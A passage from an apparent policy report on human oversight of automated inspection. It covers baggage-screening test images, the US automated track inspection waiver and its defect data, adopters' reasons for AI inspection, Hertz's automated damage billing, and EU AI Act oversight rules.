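If one image in a hundred is a test and each bag takes 21.2 seconds, an officer needs about 59 hours at the screen to complete 100 tests. If the officer finds 90 of the 100 items, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. This estimate is precise enough to identify a very weak performer, but not to show a small decline after a change of scanner.

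Alarm-only viewing complicates these tests. If the system adds the fake weapon after the software has analysed the bag, the test does not measure how well the software detects weapons. The officer may also guess that an unmarked weapon among flagged images is a test. Drawing an alarm frame around the weapon would prevent this and would measure how often officers dismiss true alarms. Unmarked weapons should still appear among the random alarms, to test whether officers search properly after the software has cleared a bag.

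Adding the weapon to the image before the software analyses it tests the software and the officer together. But CASRA warns that merging two X-ray images can leave artefacts, and that software trained on merged images may learn to detect the artefacts instead of weapons. Such software could find nearly every projected knife and still miss real ones. An airport can check for this by scanning real test items in ordinary bags and comparing the software's detection rate for them with its rate for projected images of the same items.

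## Railway track inspection in the United States

The United States lets railroads send out human inspectors less often as long as machine measurements show the track to be in good order, whereas European regulators tie their approval of baggage software to an exact set of equipment. Federal rules normally require someone to inspect most main lines twice a week, on foot or from a slow vehicle. On 5 December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), which regulates rail safety, let railroads inspect once a week instead if they also run measuring equipment over the track every month. This waiver, a temporary exemption from the rules, lasts five years.

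### What the machines measure

The inspection equipment rides on a locomotive or railcar, often in an ordinary train. It uses lasers and cameras to measure track geometry, the position and shape of the rails. It records gauge (the distance between the rails), alignment (how straight each rail runs), profile (how level each rail's surface is), crosslevel (the height difference between the rails) and warp (how quickly that difference changes). In curves, it also calculates the highest safe speed. Federal rules sort track into classes by permitted speed, with tighter limits for faster track. A reading counts as a defect if it would be acceptable only in a slower class.

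The railroads' automated track inspection is more automated measurement than learned image recognition. The equipment compares each reading with a fixed limit, much as the camera station on the circuit-board line does with solder joints, so changes in lighting and unfamiliar defects affect it less than they would a trained model. The railroads' experience is good evidence on how to divide inspection between people and a machine, but it provides almost no evidence on how well AI recognises defects in pictures.

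Automated inspection equipment covers only part of what inspectors look for. *Written Testimony of Tony Cardwell* (Cardwell, 2025) lists broken rails, rotten ties (the beams under the rails), washed-out ground and obstructions among the things the equipment cannot detect. It also can't inspect the moving parts of a switch, where trains change tracks. Cardwell is president of the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), the union that represents track inspectors.

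The railroads reply that track geometry reveals these faults indirectly. In The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, an Associated Press report, Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads argues that the rails stay in place if the ties and the stone under them are working properly, and move if they aren't. This is a good argument for slow decay, since rotten ties eventually let the rails spread, but it is much weaker for sudden failures. A rail can crack without first moving out of line, and a tree on the track doesn't change the geometry.

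### From test programmes to stalemate

A waiver dating from the 1970s lets the Long Island Rail Road have people inspect its track only once a week if it also runs a staffed measuring car every quarter. The freight railroads prefer equipment that runs without staff, and in 2018 the agency began approving test programmes in which each large railroad could combine such equipment with fewer human inspections.

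According to Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*, the freight railroad BNSF found 63% fewer geometry defects per 100 miles on its Chicago–Los Angeles line in three months of 2021 than in 2020. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports that the defect rate fell nearly fivefold in a Norfolk Southern test between Norfolk, Virginia, and Portsmouth, Ohio.

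However, these tests increased machine measurement and reduced human inspection at the same time. A railroad that measures geometry more often and repairs what it finds should end up with fewer geometry defects, whether or not people inspect less. To show that fewer human visits are safe, a test would have to compare track with full human inspection to track with fewer visits, with equally frequent machine runs on both. Several railroads never went below the legally required number of visits during their tests, so they could not have shown this. In October 2023 the agency concluded that the equipment had potential safety benefits, but this did not settle whether fewer human visits are safe.

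The policy was less settled than the railroads' figures made it appear. In January 2021 the agency gave BNSF a waiver that came to cover 4,635 miles of track. It turned down BNSF's request to add 4,717 more, but a federal court later ordered it to allow the expansion. In 2022 the agency refused Norfolk Southern a similar waiver and then ended the remaining test programmes. A working group of the agency's advisory committee met 11 times to review the results, but the committee's task ended in March 2024 without a consensus.

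That October, the Federal Railroad Administration tried another approach. Its *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024) proposed making automated runs compulsory at set intervals. Human inspections would have stayed at twice a week, according to *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), from TTD, a federation of transport unions. The unions supported the proposal, while the railroads objected that three or four automated runs a year would be too onerous. Six months later, the railroads offered monthly runs in return for fewer human inspections. The unions take this as proof that the aim was to cut labour, but it could also mean, more simply, that railroads will pay for more runs only if they save on something else.

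### What the railroads asked for and what they got

| | Railroads' request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated runs | Once a month | At least once a month |
| Deadline for dealing with a defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Deadline for a severe defect | 48 hours | Immediately |
| Return to twice-weekly visits if the track exceeds the defect limits | After two months in a row | From the next week |

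A severe defect is one that would require trains to slow down by two or more track classes. "Dealing with" a defect can mean lowering the speed limit until a crew repairs it.

The agency chose weekly visits because that had been the most common schedule in the test programmes. It relied on this precedent more than on any calculation of how many defects the lost visits would have caught. It wants to see the schedule work widely before it considers further cuts, which it may do after the first year.

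A qualified employee has to review all the data, and each reading over the limit counts as a defect unless the reviewer finds that it is wrong. For example, the gauge reading can jump on sound track at a frog, the part of a switch where one rail crosses another. After the review, someone has to measure every defect at the trackside.

The deadlines start when the reviewer validates the data, not when the train passes. The railroad has to do the review "promptly", but the agency did not specify a number of hours. A slow review could therefore leave trains running over a defect that the machine has already recorded. But when an inspector finds a defect in person, the railroad has to act at once.

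The Association of American Railroads defended the industry's 48-hour proposal in its *AAR ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) by pointing out that the rules for high-speed passenger lines allow slightly longer. The agency answered that BNSF had met the shorter deadlines under its earlier waiver without difficulty.

### How long a defect waits

People and equipment both inspect the main line, on different schedules. Unlike in the triage arrangements described earlier, the machine does not choose which track a person inspects. The important measure is how long each kind of defect goes undetected.

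Suppose that inspections take place every *T* days and that each one has a chance *D* of catching a given defect. If the defect appears at a random moment, the next inspection comes *T*/2 days later on average. Each miss adds another *T* days, and there are (1 − *D*)/*D* misses on average before the first catch, so

average wait = *T*/2 + *T*(1 − *D*)/*D* = *T*(1/*D* − 1/2)

As an illustration, suppose that an inspector catches half of all dangerously rotten ties on each visit but only one geometry defect in twenty, while the machine catches 90% of geometry defects:

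| Schedule | Average wait, rotten ties | Average wait, geometry defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person twice a week | 5 days | 68 days |
| Person once a week | 11 days | 137 days |
| Person twice a month | 23 days | 293 days |
| Machine once a month | Never found | 18 days |

Even a monthly machine run finds geometry defects much sooner than a person who inspects the track twice a week. But halving the human inspections doubles the time it takes to find rotten ties, and extra machine runs can't make up for that unless the ties also move the rails. The formula treats each inspection as an independent chance to find a defect. This overestimates how quickly people find defects, since one that is hard to see on Monday is probably still hard to see on Thursday.

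The railroads could run the machine and keep the visits, which would give them the improvement in the right-hand column without the loss in the left-hand one. The argument for fewer visits therefore has to rest on other benefits. The Association of American Railroads' *How Autonomous Track Inspection Improves Freight Rail Safety* mentions fewer falls, fewer inspection vehicle accidents at road crossings, and less need to slow or stop trains while people inspect.

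Inspectors might also use the saved time better elsewhere. According to *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety*, a submission by the Reason Foundation, a think tank that supports the waiver, 60% to 80% of the non-geometry defects that inspectors found were in switches and other special trackwork. Norfolk Southern reported that areas the machine can't inspect improved during its 18-month test because inspectors had more time for them. If so, *D* rises where most of these defects are. But the waiver doesn't require railroads to spend the saved hours this way, and the other 20% to 40% of non-geometry defects are in ordinary track, which people now visit half as often.

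The union fears the opposite effect on *D*. Its safety director, Roy Morrison, told the Associated Press that inspectors who see the same track twice a week often sense that something is wrong before they know what it is. If weekly visits lowered the chance of catching a bad tie from 50% to 40%, the average wait in the example would rise to 14 days instead of 11. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

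### The rule that brings people back

A railroad keeps the reduced schedule only while its track has no more than 2.0 defects and 0.1 severe defects per 100 miles tested. It has to calculate both rates by the Saturday after each machine run. If either rate is over its limit, twice-weekly visits resume in the next inspection week and continue until both are back within limits.

This is a form of adjustable autonomy, in which the machine's share of the work changes with conditions. The framework by Afroogh and colleagues recommended such changes but didn't name a measurement that should trigger them. Here the measurement, threshold and deadline are fixed in advance, so a manager under pressure doesn't have to decide whether conditions have become bad enough to require a change. The agency also forbids lowering the speed limit just before a run so that fewer readings count as defects, then raising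 it afterwards without repairing anything.

How strict the limits are depends on how a railroad groups its lines, because it calculates defect rates for each group as a whole. The limit for severe defects is equivalent to one per 1,000 miles tested. Union Pacific divided about 2,200 miles of track into ten groups, which average about 220 miles each. If the machine covers an average group once, a single severe defect puts that group over the limit. CSX put 40 subdivisions into one group and tested 26,730 miles in the April before it joined. In such a month, it could have 26 severe defects and still keep weekly visits throughout the group, even if all the defects were on one subdivision.

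Frequent testing also makes the limits easier to meet. If a railroad repairs each defect after the first run that finds it, later runs add miles to the calculation but no defects. Six runs a month would give about a sixth of the defect rate of one run a month on the same track. This sensibly rewards railroads for testing more, but a low rate can reflect frequent testing as well as good track.

The more serious weakness is that the trigger relies on the same instrument that replaced the visits. Cracked rails and loose fasteners can accumulate without affecting either rate. If the machine starts to miss geometry defects, the track even looks better, so the visits stay reduced when they are most needed. Random audit sampling, described earlier, would address this because it checks what the machine passed. The waiver has partial substitutes for such sampling. The agency may run its own measuring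 cars over the same track, compare its inspectors' findings with the railroad's, and pause the waiver after a derailment caused by the track, even if the railroad has met every condition.

Sending out people when there are too many geometry defects makes more sense as an incentive than as a way to find those defects, which people are poor at finding. A railroad that wants to keep the savings has to maintain its track. Bad geometry may also be a warning of bad ties and drainage, which people can find. A factory that copied the rule should choose its trigger more carefully. To decide whether to distrust its inspection system, it should look for a rise in defects that the system missed, because a rise in detected defects shows that the product is getting worse.

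### The roll-out and the first reports

Union Pacific began operating under the waiver on 29 March 2026, and BNSF began on its southern territory on 5 April. The union BMWED reports confirmation that both cut visits to once a week. CSX followed on 1 July on about 3,000 route miles, including much of the busy east coast corridor. *FRA Expands Automated Track Inspection Tests as CSX Begins July 2026 Rollout* (Burns, 2026) described the CSX roll-out as under way that month. BNSF's northern territory was due to start on 5 July, and Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on 2 August. The union estimated that nearly a third of the large railroads' track would be under the waiver from July.

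Each railroad has to report monthly, and the agency undertook to publish the reports with its own analysis. The union has summarised the data that railroads submitted before starting and the first monthly reports from Union Pacific and BNSF. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) adds figures for CSX:

| Data | Defects found by people | Of these, geometry | Defects found by machine |
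|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF, before starting | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific, before starting | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| CSX, April, before starting | 252 | 0 | 60 |
| BNSF South, first month | 2,560 | Not given | 157 |
| Union Pacific, first month | about 610 | Not given | 90 |

In BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), Cardwell concludes that people found 7.9 times as many defects as the machines in the first month, 3,573 compared with 454. The last two rows add up to only 3,170 and 247, so the union's figures don't agree, but people found far more defects by either count.

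Nearly all the defects that inspectors found were of kinds the machine doesn't measure. The machine found more than four times as many geometry defects as inspectors did on BNSF and twice as many on Union Pacific. At CSX in April, inspectors found no geometry defects in 56,989 miles, while the machine found 60 in less than half that distance.

BNSF's inspectors found at least 42 severe geometry defects before the waiver started, while the machine found 10, a result less favorable to the railroads. Inspectors may mainly notice severe defects, and they pass more often than the machine, so they may have reached some of these first. Others may have been on crossovers or on the branching routes at switches, which the monthly machine runs don't have to cover. If neither explanation holds, the machine was missing the defects that matter most. The measurements for each location would settle this,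 but the union complains that both railroads left the full measurements out of their submissions.

The union also stresses that inspectors found defects after the machine had passed, but this is evidence against the machine only if they were geometry defects that already existed on the day of the run. CSX told the agency that inspectors could not find 33% of the defects the machine reported when they were sent to verify them. Some may have been false alarms, and others may be real defects that appear only under the weight of a train, not when a person measures the empty track. Because inspectors confirmed about two in three alarms, the cry-wolf effect should be a much smaller danger than at an airport checkpoint.

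The reports also show that BNSF left more than 1,000 miles untested in the first month and Union Pacific more than 100, although the reduced visits are conditional on monthly testing. Three of Union Pacific's routes exceeded the limit for severe defects, so twice-weekly visits had to resume there. Given the size of Union Pacific's groups, very few defects may have been enough to exceed the limit.

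Three derailments occurred on Union Pacific's waiver territory in just over a month. The union calls this a warning sign, but it doesn't give the causes or say how many derailments occurred in the same weeks of earlier years. The waiver also requires railroads to report every derailment, however small the damage, so the count is hard to compare with ordinary accident statistics.

In any case, derailment counts would take years to show whether fewer inspection visits had raised the risk. If a territory normally had ten track-caused derailments a year, chance alone would produce 15 or more about once every 12 years, so one year with 15 would be weak evidence that fewer visits had raised the risk by half.

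Counting the defects that inspectors find would not show the effect of fewer visits any sooner than counting derailments. If ties rot at the same rate as before and inspectors eventually find each bad one, the monthly count stays about the same after visits are halved, even though each bad tie goes undetected for twice as long. Railroads would have to record how bad each defect was when inspectors found it. An increase in broken rails or in clusters of rotten ties would be a much earlier warning than an increase in derailments.

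### What the 26% figure counts

The union's best-known claim is that automated inspection can find only 26% of track defects. The figure comes from Cardwell's testimony to Congress that the agency requires inspections for 23 kinds of defect, of which six, or 26%, are geometry defects. It is therefore a share of defect categories, and would be the same whether geometry defects made up 1% or 90% of the defects on real track.

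The claim changed as people repeated it. TTD kept the original meaning by referring to "types of defects". On its web page, the union changed this to 26% of "all track related defects" and added that 74% of the defects inspectors identify are of kinds the machine is not designed to detect. SMART-TD (2025), another rail union, quotes Cardwell as telling a hearing that there are 27 types and the machine can detect about 27% of them. Six out of 27 would be 22%, so one of those numbers is probably wrong.

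The machine's share was even lower when measured by actual defects. If no defect appears in both columns of the table above, the machine found 9% of all defects in BNSF's data before the waiver, 5% in Union Pacific's and 19% in CSX's. But these shares count a loose bolt the same as a washed-out embankment. Neither they nor the 26% measure how much of the derailment risk each method removes, which is what a regulator needs to know.

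The railroads' favourite figures, by contrast, favour automated inspection because they concern geometry defects, the kind the machines are built to find. BNSF told the Federal Railroad Administration that manual inspection found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, compared with 4.54 where it combined automated inspection with fewer manual visits, a ratio of 454 to one. Human inspectors also cover each mile far more often than the machines do, which lowers their rate per mile. If they passed nine times for every machine run, the gap would still be about 50 to one. Leffler's *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests as CSX Prepares July 2026* quotes the Association of American Railroads' claim of reductions of up to 90%, which also concerns geometry defects.

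The union has a better argument, which doesn't depend on a percentage. Federal law already lets railroads run the machines as often as they like, so they need a waiver only to reduce visits by human inspectors. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, took a similar view after an Amtrak train derailed on bad track near Joplin, Montana, in 2021, killing three people. U.S. Senate (2025) correspondence opposing the waiver cites the Board's statement that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track". This is an expert judgement on one accident, and it doesn't establish how many visits a week are enough.

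A bipartisan bill, the Secure Tracks Act, would write the twice-weekly visits into law and keep the machines as a supplement. That would protect against defects that only people find, but it would also prevent the agency from lowering the number of visits even if the waiver's data turned out well.

### The derailments near Altoona

Five Norfolk Southern trains derailed in and around Altoona, in Blair County, Pennsylvania, in 2026. Altoona Mirror's *Joyce wants answers on string of railroad mishaps* (2026) reports that at least 100 cars left the tracks in the first four derailments, in February, March, August and October. John Joyce, the local congressman, asked the railroad why routine inspections had not identified the risk. According to Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern cars derail again in Altoona* (2026), the fifth derailment, on 1 December, was the county's 20th on the railroad's tracks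 since 2014, so 2026 had far more derailments than a typical year.

The waiver cannot explain the first two derailments, which happened months before it came into force on this track, nine days before the August derailment. According to Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026), the company told the newspaper in late October that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the machine only in addition to them. If that is right, and remained so in December, none of the five derailments shows what happens when people inspect less often.

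The cluster of derailments also does not show that full human inspection plus a machine fails to prevent derailments. Track inspection cannot prevent a derailment caused by a broken wheel or by the way the crew handles the train on a steep grade. Until investigators publish the causes, the cluster is a reason to examine this stretch of line closely, but it is not evidence for any particular number of inspection visits.

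The Altoona line could still serve as a useful comparison. Norfolk Southern says it was running the machine there alongside full human inspection, the combination that the early test programmes needed for a fair comparison. If the company has cut inspectors' visits on similar lines elsewhere, the agency could compare how severe the tie, fastener and rail defects were on each line when inspectors found them. The lines would need to have similar traffic, gradients and age, and a mountain route with five derailments in a year is hard to match.

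## Why implementers choose as they do

The American railroads publicly negotiated their level of human inspection with a regulator while a union objected. Most businesses make this choice privately, and few explain it. The available explanations come from a few interviews, suppliers, and companies that had to defend their choice after customers complained.

### The reasons adopters give

*Artificial intelligence-based system for product inspection in manufacturing (ID3)*, a case study from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes a German factory that makes parts for circuit breakers and industrial switches. An X-ray system checks solder points that are hard to see. When it flags a fault, an AI estimates whether the flag is false. A worker tests the part by hand at a separate station unless the AI considers the flag false. The factory therefore relies on the AI's "pass", as with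 the solder-joint gate that Pfab and Rothering studied.

The agency interviewed at most five people at the company. Oppermann and colleagues held workshops and interviews over two years with manufacturers in the automotive, aerospace and coating industries, but they don't say how many people took part. Technology suppliers were among the partners. The resulting ten principles for keeping workers skilled and engaged also draw on earlier research, so it is unclear which ones the manufacturers asked for.

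The evidence on food production is the opinion of one food safety and quality manager, Muriki, in *Trust, but verify*. The clearest statement on liability comes from a supplier, UVeye, which makes drive-through car scanners. Carscoops' *This Michigan Dealer Group Will Scan Your Car For Free With AI* (2026) reports UVeye's caution that its findings should assist a qualified technician, not replace one.

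| Reason | Claim | Who makes it | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | AI that does the job of a safety control needs the same validation | Muriki, one manager | Testing before reliance |
| Cost of a false alarm | Needless tests take time and concentration | EU-OSHA, up to five interviewees | AI that discards flags |
| Volume and speed | Automation raises output and cuts costs | The same interviewees | Automation |
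| Variability | The plant needs smaller, more varied batches | The same interviewees | Automation |
| Supply of skilled inspectors | Workers may lose skills or never acquire them | EU-OSHA; Oppermann and colleagues, number not given | Keeping people in practice |
| Liability | AI should assist a technician | UVeye, a supplier | A person making the decision |
| Staff acceptance | Early involvement makes workers more willing to use a system | EU-OSHA, up to five interviewees | Involving workers before installation |

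The AI in the German factory was meant to reduce false alarms, and none of the goals listed for the factory was to catch more defects. Managers can see false alarms every day as a queue of parts at the test station, but missed defects are much less visible. This probably pushes many plants towards arrangements that save labour but miss more defects.

A plant can check whether the labour saved justifies the defects missed. Suppose that 1,000 flags include ten real defects, that each manual test takes five minutes, and that an AI discards 40% of the false flags, which saves 33 hours. If it also discards 1% of the real defects, the expected loss is 0.1 defects, so the AI is worthwhile unless a miss costs more than 330 hours of a tester's time. Pfab and Rothering measured miss rates of 5% to 15% on later boards, which would lower that limit to between 66 and 22 hours. The labour saving would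 look the same, so a manager who tracks only test hours would not notice the change.

Variability is the most surprising entry in the table, because the interviewees gave it as a reason to automate. The branch makes more than 1,200 products and wants to produce small batches, so software that can switch between products is attractive, and retraining people for each variant is costly. But each new variant may also take the AI outside its training data, which can undermine its performance unless the plant tests it on each new product before letting it discard flags.

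The interviewees did not expect experienced workers to lose their skills, because these workers still test the parts that the AI flags as faulty, but they thought newcomers might find the skills harder to acquire. Oppermann and colleagues report a related worry that workers will become too dependent on AI to question its decisions or diagnose problems. Neither source measured skill, which a plant could do by having new and experienced inspectors check the same set of parts without the AI once a year.

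To win acceptance, the German company puts a member of the works council, which represents employees, on each project team. Operators attend the safety check of a new system and can veto it. Once the system is fully in service, they have to use it. The interviewees said early involvement had worked, but a handful of people at one company can't show how much it contributed.

The food industry already has a procedure for production steps, such as cooking or metal detection, where a failure could let a hazard reach the consumer. These steps are called critical control points. Plants have to show that the control at each one works and then keep checking it, for example by sending test pieces of metal through the detector. Muriki argues that AI defect detection needs equal rigour when it does the same job. This is one person's view, but it is sound advice and applies equally to a worker who does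 that job.

### When managers can see who follows the AI

Whether staff accept AI also depends on how they think their managers will judge them. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* by hiring 450 American freelancers to sort images into categories for half an hour. They chose an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch. The job paid $10, and a human-resources specialist would recommend which 30% of the workers to invite back at double pay.

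Almog randomly varied whether the specialist would see only a worker's final accuracy or also how often the worker had changed their answer after seeing the AI's. Everyone knew that the specialist had instructions to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task.

| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
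| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They were also no better at choosing when to switch. Errors rose from 20.9% to 23.6% of cases. Dividing the loss in accuracy by the fall in switching suggests a net loss of about 63 correct answers for every 100 switches the workers avoided.

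Telling workers that the specialist knew about their strong track record did not help. When they could choose a trait for the employer to praise in public feedback, those whose AI use would also appear there were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgement. Their fear was realistic, since workers who later rated others for a second job still marked people down for using AI, even though the raters' own pay depended on how accurate the chosen worker turned out to be. Three extra switches lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

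The participants were freelancers in a single session and were not looking for defects, so the size of the effect may differ in a factory. Its direction still matters for inspection, because most inspection software can record every override. Oppermann and colleagues recommend a timeline of user corrections to help improve the model. If supervisors use the same timeline to judge individuals, inspectors may overrule correct alarms to look independent. The Siemens workers who saw only a score already overruled too many correct alarms without such pressure.

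The effect would be less harmful with a poor AI, since less would be lost by avoiding its advice. A plant can still record overrides and pool them across workers to study the AI, while judging each inspector on how many defects they find in parts whose true condition the plant knows.

### Hertz's damage scanners

In autumn 2024, the car-rental company Hertz began using UVeye's scanners at Atlanta's airport. A scanner takes thousands of images as a car leaves and again when it returns, and AI looks for differences. According to The Star's *AI is making sure you pay for that ding* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, the system then created and sent damage reports automatically. An employee reviewed a report only if the customer complained after receiving the bill.

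One couple returned a minivan to Hertz in July 2025. They saw no damage, and by their account neither did the employee who inspected it. After they went through airport security, Hertz charged them $195 through the app for a dent in a door. The repair was $80, and the other $115 was fees, including the cost of detecting and estimating the damage. Hertz offered to accept $130 if they paid within a day. The renter thought the mark might be a shadow, but Hertz reviewed the case and confirmed a new dent.

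The employee's inspection was separate from the scanner's comparison, and the scanner's alarm overrode the employee's judgement. Staff at the desk had no authority to correct the alarm either, at least in a case that Carscoops describes, in which employees and managers told a renter that they had no control over the claim.

In CBS News' *Behind the controversial AI tech used to inspect rental vehicles for damages*, Hertz justified scanning by calling manual inspection "subjective and inconsistent" and saying that scanning would protect customers from charges for damage others caused. This is a real advantage, because a dated image of the car at pick-up can clear a renter. Hertz also said that more than 97% of over 675,000 scanned rentals had no billable damage.

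That percentage means that the system billed up to 3% of rentals, or about 20,000, but it doesn't show how many of those bills were wrong. If the system wrongly billed 1% of undamaged cars, about a third of the bills would be false alarms. UVeye's claim of 96% accuracy for its dealership scanners is no more informative because, according to Carscoops, the company didn't explain how it calculated the figure.

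Some disputes were about real damage rather than detection errors. The Drive, a car website, observed that Hertz was often charging for damage so minor that a human inspector might have ignored it. UVeye, which supplies the scanners, advertises that they find five times as much damage as manual checks. Hertz told The Autopian (*Customers Are Outraged With Hertz AI Scanners*) that its damage policy had not changed. But if employees used to overlook most small dents, customers faced a much stricter standard under the same written policy. UVeye says it sets the level of damage to detect for each client, so strictness is a business decision as well as a technical one.

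### What lawmakers asked and what rivals did

In August 2025, Nancy Mace, who chaired the House Oversight Committee's technology subcommittee, and another member of the US Congress wrote to Hertz that it was apparently the only American rental company to send damage assessments without human review (House Oversight Committee, 2025). They asked for a briefing within a week, partly because federal employees rent cars for work.

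Senator Richard Blumenthal asked ten questions that were closer to what an evaluator would want to know (Blumenthal, 2025). He asked how accurate the scanners and the employees were, and how Hertz measured each. He also asked for the numbers of appeals, of claims settled during the discount period, and of claims where an employee had seen no damage. The last figure would show how often the two inspections disagreed. To find out which was right, Hertz would have to examine a random sample of those cars before anyone else rented them.

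Rivals said they kept people involved. Avis described its damage assessment as "human-led", and Enterprise said it did not use such scanners. Sixt uses scanners but says an employee reviews each flag before the company makes a claim. This review should prevent many false charges, but two cases show it doesn't prevent all.

Ismail (2025), in *It's Not Just Hertz*, reports that Sixt billed one renter $605.82 for a damaged wheel. Sixt's proof was a photograph taken on the day the renter collected the car. Another renter, charged $650 after returning a car on a stormy day, noticed that the car in the pictures was dry. The pictures were marked "exit" and dated before the return. Sixt dropped both claims. A reviewer who checked only whether the pictures showed damage, and not whether the damage was new, would have approved them.

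Review after a complaint has a different weakness. One renter disputed a charge for small dents, and Hertz told The Autopian that staff had reviewed the images and confirmed new damage. The reviewer had only the AI's images, not the car itself. Hertz waived the charge after the case attracted publicity, though this doesn't prove that the dents were imaginary. The renter told CBS News that he doubted he would have got his money back without national coverage.

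By April 2026 the basic arrangement seemed unchanged. The Dallas Express' *“Microscopic Damage” Or Microscopic Scam?* still described charges as automatic. A congressional candidate had asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, to investigate, but the agency would not say whether it was doing so. Carscoops' *Hertz Says Its AI Catches Damages, JFK’s Grandson Says It’s Catching Renters* found no published figures on false alarms and no proof that Hertz was systematically charging for invisible damage.

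The industry has started to discuss standards, but these discussions don't bind rental companies. Auto Rental News' *Why Is JFK’s Grandson Interested In Your Rental Fleets?* (2026) urges companies to regulate themselves before governments do, and raises the question of whether they should absorb the cost of short scratches and scuffs. Romjue's *AI Can Supply The Damage Data, But Operators Must Apply The Judgments* (2026) describes a trade show session in May as the industry's first open discussion. The panel included rental operators and suppliers of damage-tracking software. In a separate Auto Rental News column, a writer who apparently works for a supplier calls for human review before any action that affects a customer.

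UVeye's technology is also used at car dealerships. In September 2026 a Michigan dealer group opened the first of its free scanning lanes, and it plans to open them at all 43 of its dealerships. Drivers get a report with photographs and can discuss it with an employee. A false alarm may still lead to an unnecessary repair, and the dealer has an interest in selling repairs, but the driver can decline or ask another garage before paying.

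### Who pays for a false alarm

In a factory, the company that chooses the inspection system usually pays for its false alarms, through scrapped parts or extra tests. At a rental desk, much of the cost falls on a customer who had no say in the choice, so the alarms worth acting on are different.

Suppose failing to bill for a new dent costs the company $195, and a wrong bill costs it $20 in complaint handling and lost goodwill. If it counts only its own costs, it should bill whenever the probability of new damage is above 20/(20 + 195), or about 9%. If it also counts the $195 that a wrongly billed renter pays, the cost of a wrong bill becomes $215 and the threshold rises to 215/(215 + 195), or about 52%. The $20 is invented, and nothing suggests that Hertz made this calculation. But any company that passes the cost of its errors to others has a reason to accept more of them, and the money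 it collects from wrong bills strengthens that reason.

Complaints are a poor check on the error rate. A renter who can settle for $130 today or risk $195 by disputing the charge is better off paying if the chance of winning is below a third, even if the car was undamaged. This assumes that the discount expires before the dispute is resolved, as it probably would have in one case that Blumenthal cites, where Hertz promised an answer within ten business days but the discount lasted only seven days. The time a dispute takes is another reason to pay. A company that counts only successful appeals will therefore underestimate its false alarms.

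Human review before billing would cost little compared with the fees, which came to $115 for one renter. At five minutes each, reviewing 20,000 bills would take about 1,700 hours, or $2.50 per bill if staff time costs $30 an hour. The reviewer would need both sets of photographs, their dates and the authority to cancel the charge. Better still, an employee could check the flagged spot while the renter is present, since only about three cars in a hundred would need it. A busy airport might struggle to do this at peak times, but it could hold the bill until someone has looked.

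### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets a minimum for human oversight, but only for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it. Article 26 requires businesses using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

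Neither article generally requires a person to approve every decision. Oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a triage process could comply if people can monitor it and intervene. The stricter rule that two people must separately confirm a result applies to certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features.

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as employment, as well as safety components in the operation of road traffic or in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The second is to be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

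| System | Likely status | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI that reads mammograms | High-risk, if medical-device law requires outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| AI that evaluates inspectors' performance | High-risk, as an employment use | 2 December 2027 |
| Airport baggage software | Under separate aviation security law | Only through future aviation rules |
| Camera that checks ordinary factory products | Usually not high-risk | Does not apply |
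| Rental-car damage scanner | Not a listed use | Does not apply |

Most factory inspection falls outside Article 14 because the AI examines the product without becoming part of it. Bridge inspection is harder to classify because software that helps an inspector find cracks might be too remote from the operation of road traffic to count as a safety component in it. The second row is also relevant to the visible-reliance experiment, because a plant that used AI to rate its inspectors from their override records could create a high-risk system even if the camera on the line is not one.

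The EU has moved the general starting date of 2 August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for systems in the main group of regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, just before the old deadline. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Inspection systems therefore don't yet have to meet Article 14. The law firm Cooley notes that the amendments also clarify the Act's scope, so suppliers should check their classification against the amended text.

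Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. If retraining a model for new lighting or products counted as a significant change, an owner might postpone it to avoid the duties, even as the model got worse. A supplier can reduce this risk by describing planned retraining as part of the original design.

Another European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may be more relevant to a scanner like Hertz's. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a company relies on a contract to justify such a decision, it must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. A damage charge might be significant enough to qualify. But review after a complaint could satisfy this rule, at least on paper, and Hertz's customers were dissatisfied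 with that form of review.

### Medicine factories and the draft Annex 22

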